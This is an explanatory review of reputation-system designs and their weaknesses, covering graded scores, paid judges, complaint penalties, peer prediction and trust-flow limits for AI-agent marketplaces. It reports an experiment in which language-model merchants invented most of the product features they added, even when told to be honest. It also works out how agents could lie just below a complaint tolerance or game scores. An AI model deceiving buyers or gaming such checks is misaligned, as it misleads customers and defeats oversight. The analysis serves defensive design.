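When observers judge privately, a single misread act can change their opinion of someone from good to bad, and disagreements then spread. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) makes opinions less sensitive to single acts by replacing the two labels with a score. Each observer keeps a score from −5 to 5 for everyone else, adding a point for an act that is good under the assessment rule and subtracting one for an act that is bad. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good.

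In simulated populations of 50, players could follow one of the leading eight norms, always help or never help, and they tended to imitate whoever earned more. Observers saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of those. With two reputation grades, only one of the eight norms became common. With eleven grades, three norms were in use more than 80% of the time and a fourth almost 70%. Cooperation under the best three was close to 90%, and it stayed above 80% when observers misread 10% of acts.

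The other four norms, which include simple standing and stern judging, still lost to defectors. All four approve when one player in bad standing refuses to help another, so defectors can raise their scores by refusing to help each other.

Adding grades to a reputation scale does not always help, because a wide scale preserves undeserved scores as well as deserved ones. Schmid and colleagues found that an intermediate number of grades produced the most cooperation, but they tested graded scores against random errors, not against an agent that deliberately exploits the scale's tolerance.

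Such an agent could refuse some good recipients and rely on its other good deeds to keep its score up. Suppose it helps a share h of the time and observers misread 5% of acts. Its score then rises with probability u = 0.95h + 0.05(1 − h) and otherwise falls, unless it is already at the end of the scale. In the long run, each score is ρ = u/(1 − u) times as common as the one below it, so the agent has a negative score for a share of the time equal to

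(ρ⁵ − 1)/(ρ¹¹ − 1).

The table applies this with b = 5 and c = 1, assuming everyone else is a discriminator in good standing. Each payoff covers one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Share of the time the agent helps | In good standing, two grades | Payoff, two grades | In good standing, eleven grades | Payoff, eleven grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3.75 | almost 100% | 4.00 |
| 70% | 68% | 2.70 | 99% | 4.25 |
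| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 55% | 2.23 |

The agent does best by always helping when there are two grades, but with eleven it does better by refusing three times in ten, since observers treat its refusals as noise. The simulations by Schmid and colleagues could not reveal this weakness because no player could follow such a mixed strategy. With three grades, observers tolerate much less refusal, and helping 70% of the time earns only 3.65. The right number of grades therefore depends on whether a designer is more worried about honest mistakes or deliberate exploitation.

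### Appointing public judges

Another way to stop disagreements from spreading is to let one institution judge for everybody. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models an institution with several members. Each member examines one random act by an agent and misjudges it with probability u. If enough members approve, the institution tells everyone that the agent is good.

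Under stern judging with private opinions, cooperation fails at any ratio of benefit to cost. A single public judge is enough to sustain it if

b/c > 1/(1 − 2u),

or 1.11 at an error rate of 5%. Pooling verdicts reduces errors further. With three judges and a threshold of two, a discriminator gets a bad reputation by mistake only 0.7% of the time.

Judges have to be paid, and everyone benefits from their announcements whether or not they contribute. In the model, agents gain (b − c)G per round from having the institution, where G is the share of agents in good standing. This gain is the highest tax they would rationally pay, and it equals 3.8 when b = 5, c = 1 and G = 0.95. If the institution collects a share r of that maximum, it has to deter evasion, which it does by checking each agent with probability δ and announcing that evaders are bad. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that discriminators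 who evade the tax cannot spread if δ > r, so a tax set at 10% of the maximum needs more than a 10% chance of detection. Other agents lose nothing by punishing evaders, because they save c each time they refuse to help one.

Defectors can also bribe the judges. A judge who accepts a bribe loses the job and its salary with probability β, so the smallest acceptable bribe is β times the salary. Low taxes mean low salaries, so judges are cheap to bribe. The figures in the table are for 1,000 agents, a single judge and a 1% chance of discovering a bribe.

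| Tax, as a share of the gain from cooperation | Judge's salary | Smallest bribe | Payoff of a defector who bribes | Payoff of an honest taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 0.76 | 4.24 | 3.72 |
| 10% | 380 | 3.80 | 1.20 | 3.42 |

At a 2% tax, bribery pays and would spread, but at 10% the honest taxpayer does much better. Hiring more judges from the same budget does not make the institution harder to bribe, since each judge then earns less and accepts a smaller bribe. It may even make bribery cheaper, because in practice a briber needs to pay only enough judges to reach the threshold.

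The calculation also covers only one rare briber at a time. A judge who sells 20 verdicts in the same round risks losing the salary only once, so in principle each buyer could pay a twentieth of what a lone briber would have to pay. It is therefore important to catch corrupt judges early, before many agents learn that verdicts are for sale.

### When nobody wants to pay for assessment

Without a tax, each agent would rather let others do the checking, and cooperation can collapse, as it did in Suzuki and Kimura's model. The problem is worse in markets where AI agents buy cheap services from one another, because an assessment can cost more than the transaction. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for rating such services, reports that fees and minimum amounts for third-party evaluation can be around $1, while a typical payment is one cent. Checking every such purchase is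 therefore not feasible, and the remaining options are to check a sample or use evidence that buyers produce anyway.

A penalty for locking up reputation as a stake can make reviewers' assessments more accurate. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) simulates reviewers who stake part of their reputation on a verdict and get it back, with a gain or loss, once later evidence arrives. When locking up the stake carried no penalty, a risk-neutral reviewer assessed every paper and 75% of the criticisms were correct. When the penalty was 5% of the stake, the reviewer assessed only 31% of papers, but 92% of the criticisms were correct. Cautious reviewers assessed even fewer, about one paper in nine. A system that relies on staked assessments may therefore get accurate verdicts on only a small part of what needs checking.

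### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for lying that relies only on complaints, so the marketplace doesn't need to know which claims are true. They had language models act as merchants and write product listings from catalogues of real goods. Each merchant was given some of a product's true features and could add others, true or invented. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

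A buyer misled by a false feature may complain, but so may a satisfied one. If H is the share of buyers harmed, and misled and satisfied buyers complain with probabilities d and e, the expected complaint rate is

D = dH + e(1 − H).

The marketplace converts complaints into a penalty on the merchant's reputation R, which runs from 0 to 1:

penalty = k(1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ).

The tolerance τ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest merchants normally lose no reputation. The factor 1 + λR makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check these merchants' claims less and so make fewer complaints per lie. With their values, τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a complaint rate of 5% brings no penalty. A rate of 15% lowers reputation by 0.13k for a merchant at R = 0.2 and by 0.35k for one at R = 1. Merchants with lower reputations sell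 less, but reputation recovers gradually when complaints stop.

With the tolerance, honest merchants kept 100% of their sales, compared with 89% without it and 91% under a flat penalty. The penalty with the tolerance also gave buyers and honest sellers the best combined outcome of the rules compared on all four models tested.

Fabrication barely changed when a merchant's reputation fell, even though lying was now reducing its sales. It dropped only when a note added to the merchant's prompt after each fall suggested that the merchant reconsider what might have caused the loss. When merchants kept a memory of that lesson, fabrication fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The note did not mention lying, and a neutral note at the same moments had no effect. Explaining the rule in advance worked less well, leaving fabrication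 at around 50%.

This is a problem for a marketplace, which can set penalties but usually cannot edit the prompts of other people's agents. The merchant's owner would have a reason to add such a note if lying lowered sales. The four models were all much weaker than current models, which may not need the reminder. Even if merchants keep lying, the penalty can protect buyers by sending them elsewhere.

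A merchant that understands the rule can lie just enough to keep complaints at the tolerance. If τ = (1 + m)e, setting D = τ gives

H = me/(d − e).

With e = 5%, d = 55% and m = 0.5, a seller can mislead 5% of its buyers indefinitely without penalty. When Yang and colleagues told their models to exploit this tolerance, the models misjudged it and lied far more than it allowed. A model that planned better would come closer to the limit.

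False complaints are probably a bigger danger. If an honest merchant with 100 customers gets five mistaken complaints, a rival needs only three accomplices to push the merchant's complaint rate above 7.5%. Because the penalty is heavier for trusted merchants, false complaints also do the most damage to the best ones. Yang and colleagues simulated honest but noisy complaints and left collusion for later work, so the method still needs a way to verify that complaints come from real customers.

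### Scoring reports against one another

Peer prediction rewards each rater for how well their report predicts another rater's. Suppose a service is equally likely to be good or bad, and each rater forms the right impression 80% of the time. A rater with a good impression should expect another rater to share it with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A report of "good" therefore counts as a 68% forecast that the other rater will report "good", and a report of "bad" counts as a 32% forecast of the same. The mechanism pays the rater 1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

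| What the raters do | Expected payment to a rater with a good impression |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 |
| This rater lies, the other is honest | 0.65 |
| Both always report "good" | 0.90 |

Under peer prediction, a rater does best by reporting honestly when the others do, even though nobody ever learns how good the service was. Speakers in the models of gossip lack this incentive because honest and false reports earn them the same reward. But two raters who agree always to say "good" earn more than two honest ones. Prost notes that peer prediction assumes that raters do not collude, and that uninformative equilibria may exist alongside the honest one. A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. This discourages raters from copying the expected majority, but the method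 remains vulnerable to coordination.

The payments must also be large enough to exceed the rewards for lying. In the example, a lie loses only 0.13, so the gossiper who gained 3 by slandering a rival would still lie unless the mechanism multiplied its payments by more than 23. Checking a random share of reports against audits instead of other reports would help with both problems, because colluding raters cannot control what an auditor finds.

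### Entry costs and stakes

The measures so far assume that a penalty stays with the agent that earned it. If agents can easily replace their identities, a designer has to make replacement harder or hold a deposit that the agent loses along with its reputation. A deposit of more than 5.6 deters the agent whose reputation is worth 19.4 and who would gain 25 from a betrayal, provided discovery is certain. If others discover the betrayal only half the time, the deposit must exceed 30.6, because half the sum of the deposit and 19.4 must be more than 25. If the agent can replace its identity at a loss of 3 instead of 19.4, the deposit must exceed 22 even when discovery is certain.

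Deposits tie up honest agents' money, and someone has to decide when to confiscate them. A non-refundable entry fee requires no such decision, but honest newcomers must pay as much as dishonest ones. In AgentValve, a protocol proposed by Zhang and colleagues, a new service provider can pay a fee to receive an equal amount of initial trust. An attacker must therefore pay one dollar for each dollar of purchases that this trust makes possible, even if they create 1,000 fake providers.

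Prost rejects entry fees because they exclude researchers with little money. In his design, an existing member vouches for a newcomer and locks up some reputation, which the member loses if the newcomer turns out to be fake. Each member can vouch for only a few people a year. This puts people without connections at a disadvantage instead, although newcomers can also qualify through an institution, proof that they are a real person, or independent recognition of their work.

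### Limiting trust by the links that carry it

Charging for identities only slows an attacker who can afford many of them. A stronger defence makes extra identities useless. Prost cites a theorem by Cheng and Friedman showing that an attacker with enough fake identities can always manipulate a reputation system that treats all identities alike. A resistant system therefore has to work outwards from particular agents that someone already trusts.

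One way to limit manipulation is to treat trust as a flow through a network of links, each with a limited capacity. Suppose a buyer trusts agent A up to 30 and agent C up to 5. A and C each trust one of an attacker's identities up to 10. The attacker then creates 1,000 more identities, which all claim to trust one another up to 1,000.

If the buyer wants to pay one of the new identities, the trust must pass through A or C. The route through A can carry 10, the smallest capacity of any link along it, and the route through C can carry 5. The system therefore allows a payment of at most 15, whichever fake identity receives it. For all honest buyers together, the limit is 20, the combined capacity of the two links from honest agents to the attacker. Adding fake identities or trust among them does not raise the limit, because every route must still cross one of those two links. The attacker can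 raise it only by persuading honest agents to trust it more.

This is an instance of the max-flow min-cut theorem, which holds that the flow between two points in a network can't exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates them.

AgentValve applies the limit to payments between AI agents. When a buyer pays, a program on the blockchain reserves capacity along the route so that other buyers cannot use it at the same time. If the buyer reports good service, the program releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, with capacity equal to the payment. If the buyer reports bad service, the reserved capacity disappears permanently. If the buyer does not report by the deadline, the program releases the capacity without adding a link.

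Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed the same, while two rules based on total positive feedback put 10,000 times as much at risk. The protection also blocks some payments by honest agents. In a trust network built from Ethereum transactions, 44% of sample payments were too large for any set of routes to carry, and only half went through even under the loosest limits tested. Nearly all succeeded in denser artificial networks, so the success rate may improve as a market grows. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a large purchase but several times the typical one-cent payment.

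The limit caps losses at any one moment but doesn't cap the total over time. A seller that honestly fills orders worth 100 can gain another 100 of direct trust and later betray it. If buyers don't notice and report a fraud before the deadline, the seller regains the capacity and can repeat the fraud. Malicious buyers can also pay honest sellers and then leave bad reports to destroy trust between honest agents. With routes of up to six links, these buyers can destroy trust worth at most five times what they pay.

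### Ratings from payments in Anduin

Ramji and colleagues use a similar idea to rank services rather than to approve payments. Their system, Anduin, relies on payments that agents have already made through x402, a protocol for automated purchases, so it needs no reviews. The dataset covers 66 million payments worth $6.1 million over 157 days in 2026.

Anduin rates an unfamiliar service for a buyer by finding other customers of the services the buyer already uses. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. One other customer has paid $8 to that service and $8 to the unfamiliar one, and a second has paid $1 to each. In one version of the rating, each customer contributes the smallest payment on the route from the buyer to the unfamiliar service, so the first contributes $4 and the second $1, for a rating of 5. The most accurate version pools the two customers' capacity, which gives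 a rating of 8.

An attacker can create fake customers and have them pay its own service almost for free, since it gets the money back. But those customers count only to the extent that they have also paid the translation service, which the attacker doesn't own. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at services the buyer already uses cannot raise its rating above m, however many identities it creates.

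Several rules were compared on the 813 buyers who later tried a service that was new to them but that at least two other buyers had already used. The similarity rule in the table counts how many customers an unfamiliar service shares with the buyer's existing services.

| Rule | Buyers whose next new service ranked first | Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching everyone's top 25 |
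|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Pooled flow predicts buyers' choices about as well as the similarity rule, but manipulating it costs 23 times as much for first place and about 11 times as much for a place in the top 25. The $8,259 attack cost equals 20% of what these buyers spent in 90 days, so an attacker would have to capture a good part of their spending to break even. Targeting only the biggest buyer cost much less, at $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent.

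These costs depend on two assumptions that a patient attacker could undermine. Anduin counts money spent at honest services as lost, although the attacker receives the services and may be able to use or resell them. It also assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses, but an attacker can get a service into that group by first selling something useful and cheap, then use it to send trust to its other identities. A high rating also doesn't show that a service is good, since the test measures only whether buyers went on to choose it.

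Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the currency used for most of these payments. Circle therefore has an interest in showing that payment records can replace reviews. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the cost estimates with different attackers and data, though it does not affect the proofs.

### Combining signals so that tricks conflict

No single defence covers every attack, so designers can combine several. But adding up their results is risky, because an attacker can offset a bad result on one measure with a very good one on another. Prost's proposal for scientific publishing, MagMell, instead uses the lowest of several signals. He compares this to treating an infection with several drugs at once, so that resistance to one is not enough for the pathogen to survive.

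Suppose an author scores 50 for recognition and 50 for the trustworthiness of those who cite the work. Fake citations raise the first score to 56 but lower the second to 46, so the average rises to 51 while the minimum falls to 46. In a simplified linear model, Prost proves that either some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and the attacker's gain has no limit, or the gain is at most the difference between the author's highest and lowest honest signals. In the second case, an author with honest signals of 40, 60 and 70 could gain no more than 30. Taking the minimum does not prevent the first case, so the designer still has to choose signals where inflating one lowers another.

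MagMell, Prost's design for a research reputation system, has a defence against manipulation at each stage. Users must have someone vouch for their identity or prove it another way. They cannot assess a paper until they have had time to read it, about 15 minutes for 7,000 words. Reviewers stake reputation on their assessments and lose 1.5 times as much for unfounded criticism as for equally unfounded praise. Trust spreads from several sets of selected researchers, and citations from outside a paper's community count for more than those from within it. Prost has not built the system, and he tested the rankings on artificial data.

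The table shows how attacks changed the rank of a newcomer with one strong paper, in percentage points and before deducting any costs.

| Attack | Minimum of the signals | Average of the signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 |
| 20 citations from fake identities | −60.0 | +14.6 |
| 400 citations from fake identities | −61.8 | +42.0 |
| 400 citations from a group that cites one another | −61.8 | −10.7 |

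Using the minimum defeats every large attack here, while using the average benefits attackers more as they add fake citations. But a small batch of generated papers still helps an attacker under the minimum, because the system can't penalize honest authors for having a few uncited papers.

The strong reaction to fake citations may let people slander rivals in a new way. Authors can't stop others from citing them, so an enemy with 20 fake identities could cite a newcomer and lower the newcomer's rank by 60 points. MagMell sends such sudden losses to a human examiner, who can restore the rank, and it makes identities hard to obtain. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how many cases examiners can handle.

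The minimum also ranks honest authors less accurately, with a correlation between rank and true quality of 0.51, compared with 0.62 under the average. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least 10 points and went to an examiner, and this happened nearly three times as often to those with unusual but legitimate habits as to the rest. Criticism was especially hard to check because few people read a paper after it has been criticised, so evidence of whether the critic was right rarely arrives.

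### Newcomers, privacy and power

Most defences against false identities put unknown agents at a disadvantage. Anduin leaves a service without a rating until a customer of the buyer's existing services has tried it, and a buyer without past payments gets no ratings. In MagMell, a new identity starts near the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts would still rank higher if they replaced their identity with a new one. Starting newcomers at the median would give about half of all honest accounts a reason to do so, while starting them lower would make it harder for good newcomers to find readers. Friedman and Resnick identified this drawback of easily replaced pseudonyms. A designer can decide who bears the burden but can't remove it while names remain replaceable.

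Better evidence also means less privacy. Anduin works because anyone can see who paid whom. MagMell also publishes what each member reads and when, which it needs to enforce the reading time and settle bets on papers. These records would make up 94% of its log. Public records can also expose critics to retaliation. Prost proposes that reviewers sign under pseudonyms that still affect their own reputations, but nobody has yet designed the cryptography to combine this with stakes and sanctions. Until then, junior researchers who criticise senior ones have to do so openly, which may suppress the negative reports that a reputation system most needs.

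Someone also has to choose the judges, the tolerance for complaints or the agents from whom trust spreads. AgentValve's guarantees depend on its initial trusted agents being honest. In MagMell, a committee of institutions maintains the record. If it has ten members, four acting together can censor entries and seven can approve entries that break the rules, although others could prove that they had done so. Prost proposes drawing the initial trusted researchers partly by lottery, in five separate groups, and using the median of the groups' trust scores. An attacker would then need to capture three groups to control the result. Staked criticism also concentrates influence, because it favours people with enough reputation to risk some of it.

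### Agents that adapt to the rule

Publishing the rules lets honest agents understand and challenge their scores, but it also lets manipulators learn what they can do without penalty. A merchant can keep complaints against it just below the tolerated level, and an agent with a graded score can work out how often to refuse. Secrecy is unlikely to help for long, because an agent can learn a hidden rule by trying different actions, much as the learner built by Lin and colleagues inferred how its opponents used ratings.

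Random audits become only slightly less effective when the operator publishes the audit rate, because agents still don't know which acts the inspector will choose. Trust-flow limits also still hold when published, because their proofs assume an attacker who knows the rule. Scoring agents by the minimum of several signals makes it harder to learn to manipulate the score by trial and error. When an agent's signals are all equal, raising one brings no reward until the others rise too, whereas an average rewards each increase. However, an agent that can read the rule and plan could look for a way to raise all the signals at once. The designer therefore needs to search for such strategies before attackers do, and search again whenever agents become more capable or find a new trick.
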